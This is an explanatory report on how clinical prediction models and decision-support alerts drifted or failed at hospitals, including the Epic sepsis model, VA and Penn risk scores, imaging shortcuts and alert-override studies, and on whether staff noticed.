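The pause may still have been a good decision. Nurses had less time than usual, and a hospital can reasonably silence alerts it cannot act on, even if they are correct. But Wong and colleagues do not report how many sepsis cases the silenced alerts would have caught, so we cannot tell whether the pause was better for patients than leaving the alerts on or raising the threshold.

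A comparison with the other three health systems, in New York, Boston and St. Louis, might have helped. Singh said the rise in sepsis scores seemed common at hospitals around the country, but Wong and colleagues mention a pause only at Michigan. They don't report whether the other systems changed their alerts or received complaints from nurses, or which thresholds those systems used in practice. Many institutions use 5 or 6, so the study's counts may differ from what staff at the other systems saw.

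### The decline in the veterans' risk score

Kolla and colleagues did measure the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's risk score. As described earlier, the share of high-risk veterans (those with the top tenth of scores) who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers estimate that this decline added about 18,300 false positives among some 5.5 million veterans.

The researchers link the decline to the pandemic, but their yearly figures complicate this explanation. They took each veteran's score from the end of December and measured the outcome in March. Among high-risk veterans, 18.4% of those scored in December 2018 had the outcome, compared with 15.7% of those scored in December 2019 and 14.3% of those scored in December 2020. About two-thirds of the drop therefore came with the December 2019 scores, although the pandemic disrupted US hospitals only in the last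 weeks of that follow-up.

Among all veterans, the outcome rate was 20% lower that winter than the winter before. If the disruption covered the last two of the 13 weeks, the rate would have fallen by only about 15% even if admissions and deaths had stopped completely during those two weeks. Something else probably contributed, and Kolla and colleagues mention data quality and diagnostic criteria among the factors that can change an outcome rate. They analyzed 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020 as separate periods, so the largest yearly drop came between the two periods.

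The evidence on causes is also mixed. Nineteen of the model's inputs changed markedly, mostly in 2020, including clinic visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and laboratory measurements. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, it drifted just as much, which is evidence against those inputs being the main cause. Prevalence shift is more consistent with that result, and with the score continuing to identify about half of the veterans who were later hospitalized or died.

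A single doctor would probably not have noticed the decline. Suppose a primary care doctor has 1,200 patients, with 120 in the top tenth of predicted risk. About 22 of those 120 would have been hospitalized or died within 90 days at the old rate, and about 17 at the new one. Chance alone would typically move the count by about four.

Managers who looked at totals could have missed the change too. Several VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Kolla and colleagues calculated a version of this share and found that it was 2.9% in 2018, 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020, so care seemed stable. Over the same period, the proportion of these palliative care patients who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

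Researchers found the decline by comparing scores with outcomes. They began their analysis in January 2023, about three years after the largest drop, and published it in August 2025. The senior author, VA oncologist Ravi Parikh, said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that clinicians had experienced the underlying changes firsthand, with fewer laboratory tests and patients who were less acutely ill staying at home. He also said that corrections too often come only after retrospective studies reveal a problem. Clinicians could therefore know that care had changed without knowing how the change had affected the score.

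### Missing prompts in cancer care

Parikh had earlier studied a model whose failure was even harder for its users to see. Cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania had used it since January 2019 to predict which patients would die within 180 days. Doctors received a prompt to consider discussing a patient's wishes for future care when the predicted risk was 10% or more.

*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared visits before March 2020 with visits from June to December 2020. Among patients who died within 180 days, the share the model had flagged fell from 59% to 42%, although patients in the two periods were similar in age, number of other illnesses and death rate.

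Missing blood tests partly explain why the average predicted risk fell from 13.2% before the pandemic to 11.0% in the later period. The model used recent laboratory results, and the share of visits with no preceding tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, while telemedicine grew from almost nothing to 26.4% of visits. In the later period, predicted risk averaged 1.5% for visits without tests and 14.0% for the others. If the share without tests had stayed at 17.7% and these two averages had been the same, the overall average would have been 11.8%, so the extra missing tests explain a little over a third of the drop. Parikh and colleagues note that differences they could not measure, such as how far the cancer had spread, may also have contributed.

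Nurses at Michigan could see the extra alerts and complain about them. The error at Pennsylvania was harder to notice because the share of visits classified as high-risk fell, from 35% to 28%. An oncologist would have had to think of patients the model should have flagged, and the deaths that confirmed the error could come months later.

The fall in prompts was much easier to see in the clinics' totals. By the earlier formula, 276 visits are enough to detect a drop from 35% to 28%, and the clinics had about 2,300 visits a week. A daily count of prompts could have revealed the change almost at once, without any data on deaths. It would have given somebody a reason to check whether the model was missing people or the patients were healthier, though the count alone would not have shown which.

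Parikh and colleagues posted their findings in March 2022, almost two years after the change began. The predicted risks had started to return to normal toward the end of 2020, presumably because patients had resumed their usual care, although the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), describes the decline as sustained. Parikh and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider retraining such models, but the return toward normal makes the right correction less obvious. A model retrained on patients from mid-2020, when many people were avoiding hospitals, would have learned how missing blood tests related to mortality at that time, and that relationship might not have held a year later.

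Models built for COVID-19 also faced distribution shift. In *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, researchers at six Dutch hospitals simulated building a model after the first wave and using it in the second. The model ranked patients better than a general early warning score, with a partial AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.72. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, however, a model that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients was trained on data up to October 2020 and tested on patients from November and December. It did worse than in a test that mixed the months together.

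### Models that held up

Other models lost little accuracy even when staff would almost certainly have noticed the change in patients, so noticing such a change was not enough to tell that a model had stopped working. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested a model that predicts whether an emergency patient at Southampton General Hospital in England will need admission. When the pandemic began, far fewer people walked in, fewer came with wounds, and patients were older and more likely to need admission. The model's AUC did not measurably fall in the first few weeks, and it was 0.826 in the test on patients from the pandemic, compared with 0.856 before.

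In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed six models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on data up to 2021. No model's AUC changed significantly from year to year, and they saw no surge of alerts during the pandemic. At one hospital, a center for heart disease and diabetes, the sepsis model missed fewer cases than before.

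At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was equally common in both years. Alerts per case of sepsis rose from about seven to about ten. The likely cause was that patients' records had grown longer, which gave the model more data that could trigger an alert. The rise began before COVID-19, so someone who first noticed it in 2020 might have blamed the pandemic.

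This test was fairly lenient. Most of the researchers worked for the company that developed the models, and they evaluated the predictions at the end of each stay, when the record was complete. A short surge can also be hard to see in yearly figures. If the community hospital's alert rate had doubled for six weeks in 2020, the rate for the year would have risen by about 12%, almost exactly the actual increase. Similar increases in other years make a steady trend more likely, but only weekly figures could confirm it.

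A steady AUC does not guarantee that a model still performs well. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found that models predicting death after surgery became much worse at finding the patients who would die while flagging few who would survive, yet the AUC of one type of model hardly changed.

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, monitored a model running in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. From October 2021 to September 2022, they plotted its monthly performance on control charts, which mark the range of ordinary variation. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, but the model's performance triggered no alarm. The average AUC was 0.78, in line with earlier tests. But monthly values ranged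 from 0.68 to 0.86 without an alarm, so the charts could have detected only a large decline.

### What the records can show about users

| Model | Did staff see its output? | What changed | Who found the change, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Michigan | Yes | More alerts, accuracy not measured | Nurses, from their workload | At most four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission |
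| Veterans' risk score | Yes | More false positives | Researchers, from scores and outcomes | About three years until the analysis began |
| Cancer mortality, Pennsylvania | Yes | More missed deaths | Researchers, from scores and outcomes | Almost two years until they posted the findings |
| Emergency admission, Southampton | No | Slightly lower AUC | Researchers, in a test on past records | About a year and a half until publication |
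| Six models, Germany | No | More alerts at one hospital, calibration changes in some models | Developers, in a test on past records | About five years until publication |
| Blood cultures, Amsterdam | No | No decline detected | Researchers, from monthly charts | None to measure |

The tests in Southampton, Germany and Amsterdam can show whether a model got worse, but not whether users would have noticed, because no clinician saw the predictions. Of the other three cases, Michigan had staff reports of a rise in alerts, while the studies of the veterans' score and the cancer model do not mention any reports from users. Users of those two models may still have noticed a change. Scores and outcomes would not show that an oncologist found the prompts odd in the summer of 2020 and mentioned it to a colleague, or quietly stopped relying on them.

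Such an adjustment might still show up in what clinicians did, which we can check roughly using the palliative care figures from Kolla and colleagues. From these we calculate that, among high-risk veterans in 2018, about 6.1% of those who were later hospitalized or died had a palliative care visit, compared with 2.2% of the others. In 2020 the figures were 6.0% and 2.2%. Staff therefore distinguished between the two groups about as well as before, with no sign of becoming more selective as false positives increased. The check is weak, because many of these visits may have been unrelated to the score, and some probably took place before the December score in the data.

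The Michigan case is also on record partly because the committee's chair was a researcher who wrote about it. A hospital where nurses complained just as early but nobody published an account would look the same in these data as one where nurses put up with the extra alerts. To tell them apart, researchers would need dated complaints, committee minutes and logs of changes to alert settings. With those, they could also measure how long a complaint took to reach someone who could act on it.

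## Sepsis and imaging models moved to new hospitals

A model moved to a new hospital can face distribution shift from the first day, because the patients, equipment and record-keeping habits differ from those where it was built. *External validation* means testing a model on data from a new place. Epic built its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time researchers published the first large independent test of its accuracy.

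### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's information sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the results were as follows:

| Group | Hospitalizations |
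|---|---|
| With an alert | 6,971 (18% of all) |
| With sepsis | 2,552 (7% of all) |
| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| With sepsis, an alert and no timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

The last row matters most for a model meant to catch sepsis that clinicians miss, and news reports often misstated it. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich wrote that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. But the 7% is a share of all sepsis cases, including those that clinicians treated promptly. Of the 843 sepsis cases the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics. Excluding those 660 from the total raises the model's share of missed cases to at least 9.7%.

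About one in eight patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, and only one in 38 had sepsis and was overdue for antibiotics.

### Setting, definition or counting

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how sepsis and its onset were defined, so the gap may not be an effect of moving the model to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but did not use the clinically meaningful definition of sepsis.

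Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that a model's AUC can depend heavily on which scores are counted. They analyzed 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, keeping the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis the same. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (common early steps when doctors suspect sepsis), it was 0.47, no better than chance.

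The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already recognized the infection. Kamran and colleagues compare this to looking over clinicians' shoulders. But this is only part of the explanation, because the performance of a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, as predicting earlier is harder and there is less data. The last comparison may also be unfair to both models because it used each patient's highest score. A patient without sepsis or any of these orders often had days to reach a high score, while patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within hours.

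An earlier test shows roughly how the model performs when the hospital changes but the definition of sepsis stays closer to Epic's. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis in 8,206 hospitalizations at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. The AUC was 0.73, just below Epic's range. But the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, so staff had often started to investigate before the model flagged the patient.

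If counting explains most of the gap, the model may have been just as weak at finding unrecognized sepsis in the hospitals where Epic built it. In that case, staff at Michigan would have had no decline to notice.

### The developer's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said the model might have helped the 183 patients who received antibiotics late. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, a spokesperson added that customers could see the full formula.

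The point about the threshold is weak. Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for real alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63, because it does not depend on a threshold. Tuning could not have changed how the first version ranked patients either, because its coefficients were fixed, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

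The point about the 183 patients is stronger. There were about four of them a week, and earlier treatment might have saved some of their lives. To reach them, the hospital would have had to respond to alerts for about 153 patients a week, and records alone cannot show whether it would have treated the 183 sooner.

In a trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, both clinicians and pharmacists in the emergency department received the Epic sepsis model's alerts. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour faster. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, said in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that pharmacists valued the system most because they felt more connected to the decisions. The benefit may therefore have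 come as much from who received the alerts as from how well the model ranked patients. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

### Which hospitals did worse

In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the Epic sepsis model's performance across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

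A higher rate of sepsis alone would not lower the AUC, so the rate is more likely a sign of a sicker mix of patients. With only nine hospitals, it is also hard to separate the effects of cancer from those of other illnesses, because the hospitals that treat the most complicated patients tend to have more of both.

Dutta and colleagues tested the model's second version within one health system and found the same pattern. The model's AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure is higher partly because 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. A hospital that includes many such patients in its test will get a higher AUC, even if the model is no better at identifying septic patients on its wards.

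### The revised model

Epic released the second version in 2022, replacing the original regression with a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can retrain the new model on their own patients' data. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. The company said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

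*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Singh and Tarabichi are among its authors. The second version of the model had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had recognized the sepsis. Detecting sepsis before clinicians did was the first version's main weakness, so the improvement is substantial.

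Moving the model between hospitals is still difficult. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta a threshold of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour, so Michigan had to exclude the 30% of its sepsis cases that met the criteria in that hour without one.

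It remains unclear how much local retraining helps. All four systems had retrained the model, so the study could not show how it would have performed without retraining. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version at three Boston-area hospitals. It reported an AUC of 0.86, close to the 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues got after retraining at another Boston system. But the patients differed, and a fair comparison would run both versions on the same patients.

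Tuttle and colleagues also show that a per-patient AUC may not reflect what users experience. They calculated the 0.86 from each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, during the whole stay. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour instead, the AUC averaged 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours is a common remedy for *alert fatigue* (paying less attention to alerts because most need no action), but it could suppress a true alert that followed a false one, and it lowered the AUC to 0.53.

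| What varied | What stayed the same | AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scores counted | First version, hospital, definition | 0.47 to 0.87 | Kamran and colleagues |
| Hospital | First version, definition, counting | 0.65 to 0.84 | Wong, Currey and colleagues |
| Hospital | Second version (retrained at each), definition, counting | 0.82 to 0.92 | Wong, Currey and colleagues |
| Definition of sepsis | Second version, patients | 0.85 to 0.94 | Dutta and colleagues |
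| Highest score per patient or hourly predictions | Second version, hospitals, definition | 0.62 to 0.86 | Tuttle and colleagues |

The gap between Michigan's result and Epic's range was 0.13 to 0.20. Either the choice of scores or the choice of hospital could produce a difference that large, so we can't tell exactly how much each cause contributed.

### What bedside staff knew

Researchers measured the first version's failures by comparing its scores with patient records. These validation studies did not survey staff, and evidence about what nurses and doctors had noticed by then is thin and partly contradictory.

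The best evidence that hospital staff had concerns about the model comes from a STAT investigation in July 2021. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. But STAT published its investigation a month after the Michigan test, so it does not establish that the employees had reached this view independently or had reported it earlier. A summary by NHLBI, the US heart and lung institute, is evidence against earlier concern at Michigan, because it describes the model as less effective than Michigan's own doctors had originally thought.

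STAT also found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. Epic replied that the program required a sepsis model but not necessarily its own. The payments gave hospitals a reason to keep a sepsis model running, though they do not prove that anyone ignored complaints. Epic also cited falls in sepsis deaths of 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale after they introduced its model. Managers who saw these figures could reasonably have believed the model worked, although death rates can fall for other reasons.

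A nurse would have had trouble telling the advertised model from the one she had. Suppose the AUC had been 0.80 and the scores of patients with and without sepsis followed bell curves of equal width. With the same number of alerts, about 21% of alerted patients would have had sepsis, instead of 12%. By the earlier formula, a nurse would need to learn the outcomes of about 110 alerted patients to detect the difference. At two a week, that would take about a year, and she would have to know to expect 21%.

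The missed cases would have been even less visible, like the missing prompts at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics.

The lateness of the alerts was much easier to see. Staff who kept getting alerts about patients already on antibiotics could have noticed within days that the alerts gave them little new information. But a late alert also matches what the clinician has already decided, so staff could just as easily have taken it as confirmation that the model works. This is a problem for the argument that a failing model will conflict with its users' judgment, because alerts that come after users' decisions will often match them.

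Some users may have responded to the model's problems without reporting them. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off. A doctor who tunes out alerts may avoid some bad advice, but doing so doesn't warn the next hospital that installs the model.

Hospitals were slow to change even after evidence was published. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan test, over 100 health care organizations still used the first version of the model, by Epic's count, while 95 used the second. Some hospitals now test the model before they rely on it. Tuttle's and Dutta's teams both ran the second version without showing clinicians its scores.

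### How imaging models learn the hospital

An imaging model can fail in a new hospital because it has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that appears with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

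Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia in the combined data, but only about one in five of those without it. A model that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image would have achieved an AUC of 0.861.

A neural network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two institutions. It did so partly by using the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, which differed between hospitals.

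Zech and colleagues then trained a pneumonia model on both sets of images. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana. To check the cause, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the two institutions. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on images from the two institutions but not on those from Indiana. So adding data from a second hospital can make a model look better without making it more reliable elsewhere.

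Models trained only on NIH images or only on Mount Sinai images performed as well on Indiana images as on images from the hospital where they were trained, but NIH models did worse on Mount Sinai images and vice versa. A radiologist who knew only that a model came from another hospital could not have predicted this difference.

Suppose a model has learned that a token on an X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five, and a new hospital puts that token on every X-ray. A patient whose true risk is 10% gets a score of about 36%. If the image shows a faint shadow, that score looks like a cautious reading of a difficult case. The radiologist cannot see how much the token contributed to the score because she has no version of the image without it. Knowing about the equipment would help no more than it did with the hip-fracture model.

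If many scores were inflated, the radiologist might still notice the number of flags. If the model instead relied on a token that the new hospital never used, its scores would be too low, and a patient with a true risk of 40% would get a score of about 12%. The radiologist would then have to notice that flags were missing. An analyst with images from several hospitals can find either error by testing whether a model can identify which hospital an image came from, and whether its accuracy drops on images from a hospital it has never seen.

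## Alert overrides and undetected malfunctions in clinical decision support

Hospital software usually logs whether staff follow an alert or dismiss it, whereas doubts about a sepsis model may go unrecorded. Most research on dismissed alerts, known as overrides, concerns *clinical decision support*, the alerts and reminders built into electronic health records, such as a warning that two drugs may interact. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and are simpler than predictive models, but they too can fail when a hospital changes its drug codes, laboratory tests or software.

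### How often staff override alerts

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they see. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates of 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found a similar range, 46% to 96%. For drug-interaction alerts alone, the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies between 55% and 96%.

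Many of these overrides are good decisions. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. Researchers judge an override by reading the patient's chart and comparing the decision with published guidelines. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, reviewers judged 338 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts (68%) appropriate. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

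Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in reviewers' standards. Poly and colleagues list another outpatient study, covering the same three years as the Harvard one, in which reviewers approved only 12% of drug-interaction overrides. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but that shows only that they applied the same criteria.

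A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that staff are careless or that the alerts are useless. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US evidence review, reports moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with medication alerts reduce medication errors, even though staff override many of the alerts.

### How alert fatigue arises and how to measure it

Alert fatigue is a worse problem than a high override rate, because staff who have it also dismiss alerts they should follow. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, list three proposed mechanisms. A large number of alerts can overload people's attention, repetition can make them less sensitive to each new alert, and frequent irrelevant alerts can teach them to distrust the system. A doctor who has dismissed 20 warnings about harmless drug interactions in a morning may dismiss the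 21st without reading it, even though it is about a dangerous combination.

Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue directly. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one reported how it measured fatigue, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. A doctor who reads 100 alerts and correctly dismisses 95 has the same override rate as one who dismisses 95 without reading them.

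Comparing override rates across types of alert can help to show whether doctors are overriding alerts because of fatigue. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the cause, staff would override all types at similarly high rates. If staff mainly dismiss one type, they may have misjudged its importance, or the alert may be poorly designed. To measure fatigue directly, Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after accounting for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure.

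### Whether overrides can reveal a shift

If staff dismiss wrong alerts and follow correct ones, their overrides should increase when a model gets worse. In an invented example, a shift cuts the share of correct alerts from 10% to 5% while the number of alerts stays the same. We can use the earlier formula, again with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, to work out how many alerts it takes to detect the change in the override rate:

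| How staff respond | Overrides before | Overrides after | Alerts needed | Doctor who gets 20 a month | Hospital with 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every correct alert and no other | 90% | 95% | 184 | Over nine months | Six days |
| Accept a fifth of correct alerts and no other | 98% | 99% | 987 | Over four years | One month |

Habitual dismissal makes the change more than five times as hard to detect. But the hospital can still detect it within a month by pooling everyone's overrides, even if no individual doctor suspects anything, because accepted alerts fall from about 20 per thousand to 10. This works only if staff still accept correct alerts more often than incorrect ones. If they accepted 2% of alerts at random, the override rate would stay at 98% however bad the model became.

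The hospital also can't tell from an increase in overrides what caused it. Suppose the model is unchanged, but staff become more tired of its alerts and accept a tenth of the correct ones instead of a fifth. The override rate again rises from 98% to 99%. To tell whether the shift or fatigue was the cause, the hospital would have to review the charts behind dismissed alerts. About 4% of those alerts would have been correct after the shift, compared with 9% if fatigue was the cause. By the same formula, reviewing about 160 charts would be enough.

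The measure that Ray and colleagues propose could be misleading here. Before the shift, 92% of responses are appropriate (the 90% of alerts that are wrong and dismissed, plus the 2% that are correct and accepted). After the shift, 96% are appropriate, which makes the staff appear more careful when the model has actually become less accurate.

The Mayo Clinic found a change in practice by looking at its alert overrides. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts there from January to June 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 warned when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19.

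The data showed a change but not its cause. Mayo's panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with the alert, and technical staff found no fault in its logic. Interviews then pointed to the masking policy and to problems with the alert itself. Nurses at the hospital with the most overrides thought infection-control staff were responsible for checking isolation precautions, and many of these nurses were new. The policy change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it applied throughout Mayo but most of the overrides came from one site. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff, without a pop-up.

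The Mayo case is better evidence for counting alerts than for tracking override rates. Staff already overrode 95% of the alerts that were increasing, so the rate had little room to rise. The number of overrides spiked, and a simple count of alerts would probably have shown the spike too.

The comments that staff type when they dismiss an alert can be more informative than override rates. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites, five of which were found through override comments. In one, emergency staff kept dismissing a reminder to give insulin, with comments such as "Patient already received insulin", because the alert's logic missed some earlier doses. An override rate could not have revealed that fault, so hospitals have reason to read the comments as well as count overrides. Bank guidance also calls for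 analysis of overrides.

### Four malfunctions at a Boston hospital

The closest field evidence on whether users notice a broken system comes from Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. They investigated four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They projected normal alert numbers from the periods before and after each fault to estimate how many alerts it had added or removed.

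| Alert | Cause | Duration | Who found it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New internal code for the drug | Over three years | A researcher, by chance during a demonstration | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 850 days | Researchers, from a graph of past alerts | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | Many users, immediately | 859,182 extra alerts |
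| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | Failure of a drug classification service | 19 days | Users, almost immediately | 69,592 extra alerts |

The amiodarone fault resembles a shift in a model's inputs. Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can damage the thyroid, so the alert recommended a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients would not have triggered the alert in their first year anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. Alerts then slowly declined as new patients replaced old ones. Over the whole period, the alert still appeared 71% as often as expected.

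The alert for lead testing, which Massachusetts law requires, stopped completely for two-year-olds. The alerts for children aged one, three and four still worked. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, and left their values blank, so no child could meet them. Somebody removed the faulty conditions in 2011 without recording why. A user may have complained, but the hospital's log of rule changes has no record of it. The researchers discovered the episode more than a year later, when they graphed all 201 active alerts.

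The other two faults were easy to notice. After the software upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram, a Pap smear and cholesterol screening for a healthy two-month-old boy. When the classification service failed, it stopped identifying any drugs as antiplatelets (drugs such as aspirin that help prevent blood clots), so the system reminded doctors to prescribe antiplatelets to patients who were already taking them. In both cases, the system produced more than three times the expected number of alerts.

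Even prompt reports did not always lead to a quick repair. Users reported the antiplatelet fault almost immediately, but the technical teams took several weeks to trace it to a server restart in a separate system. In the meantime, doctors received about 3,700 unnecessary alerts a day. The cause of the lead fault was even harder to find because the manual log was incomplete and the automatic one was faulty. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what had changed.

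Wright and colleagues were also surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were unaware of. This suggests that professionals notice some failures, but that what they notice doesn't always reach someone who can act on it.

### Why missing alerts are hard to notice

A false alert gives the user something specific to check. A doctor who reads a reminder to prescribe aspirin can see that the patient already takes it. When an alert is missing, the doctor has to remember the rule, realize that it applies to this patient, and then wonder why no reminder appeared. Doctors who rely on the alert to remember the rule are therefore the least likely to notice when it stops appearing.

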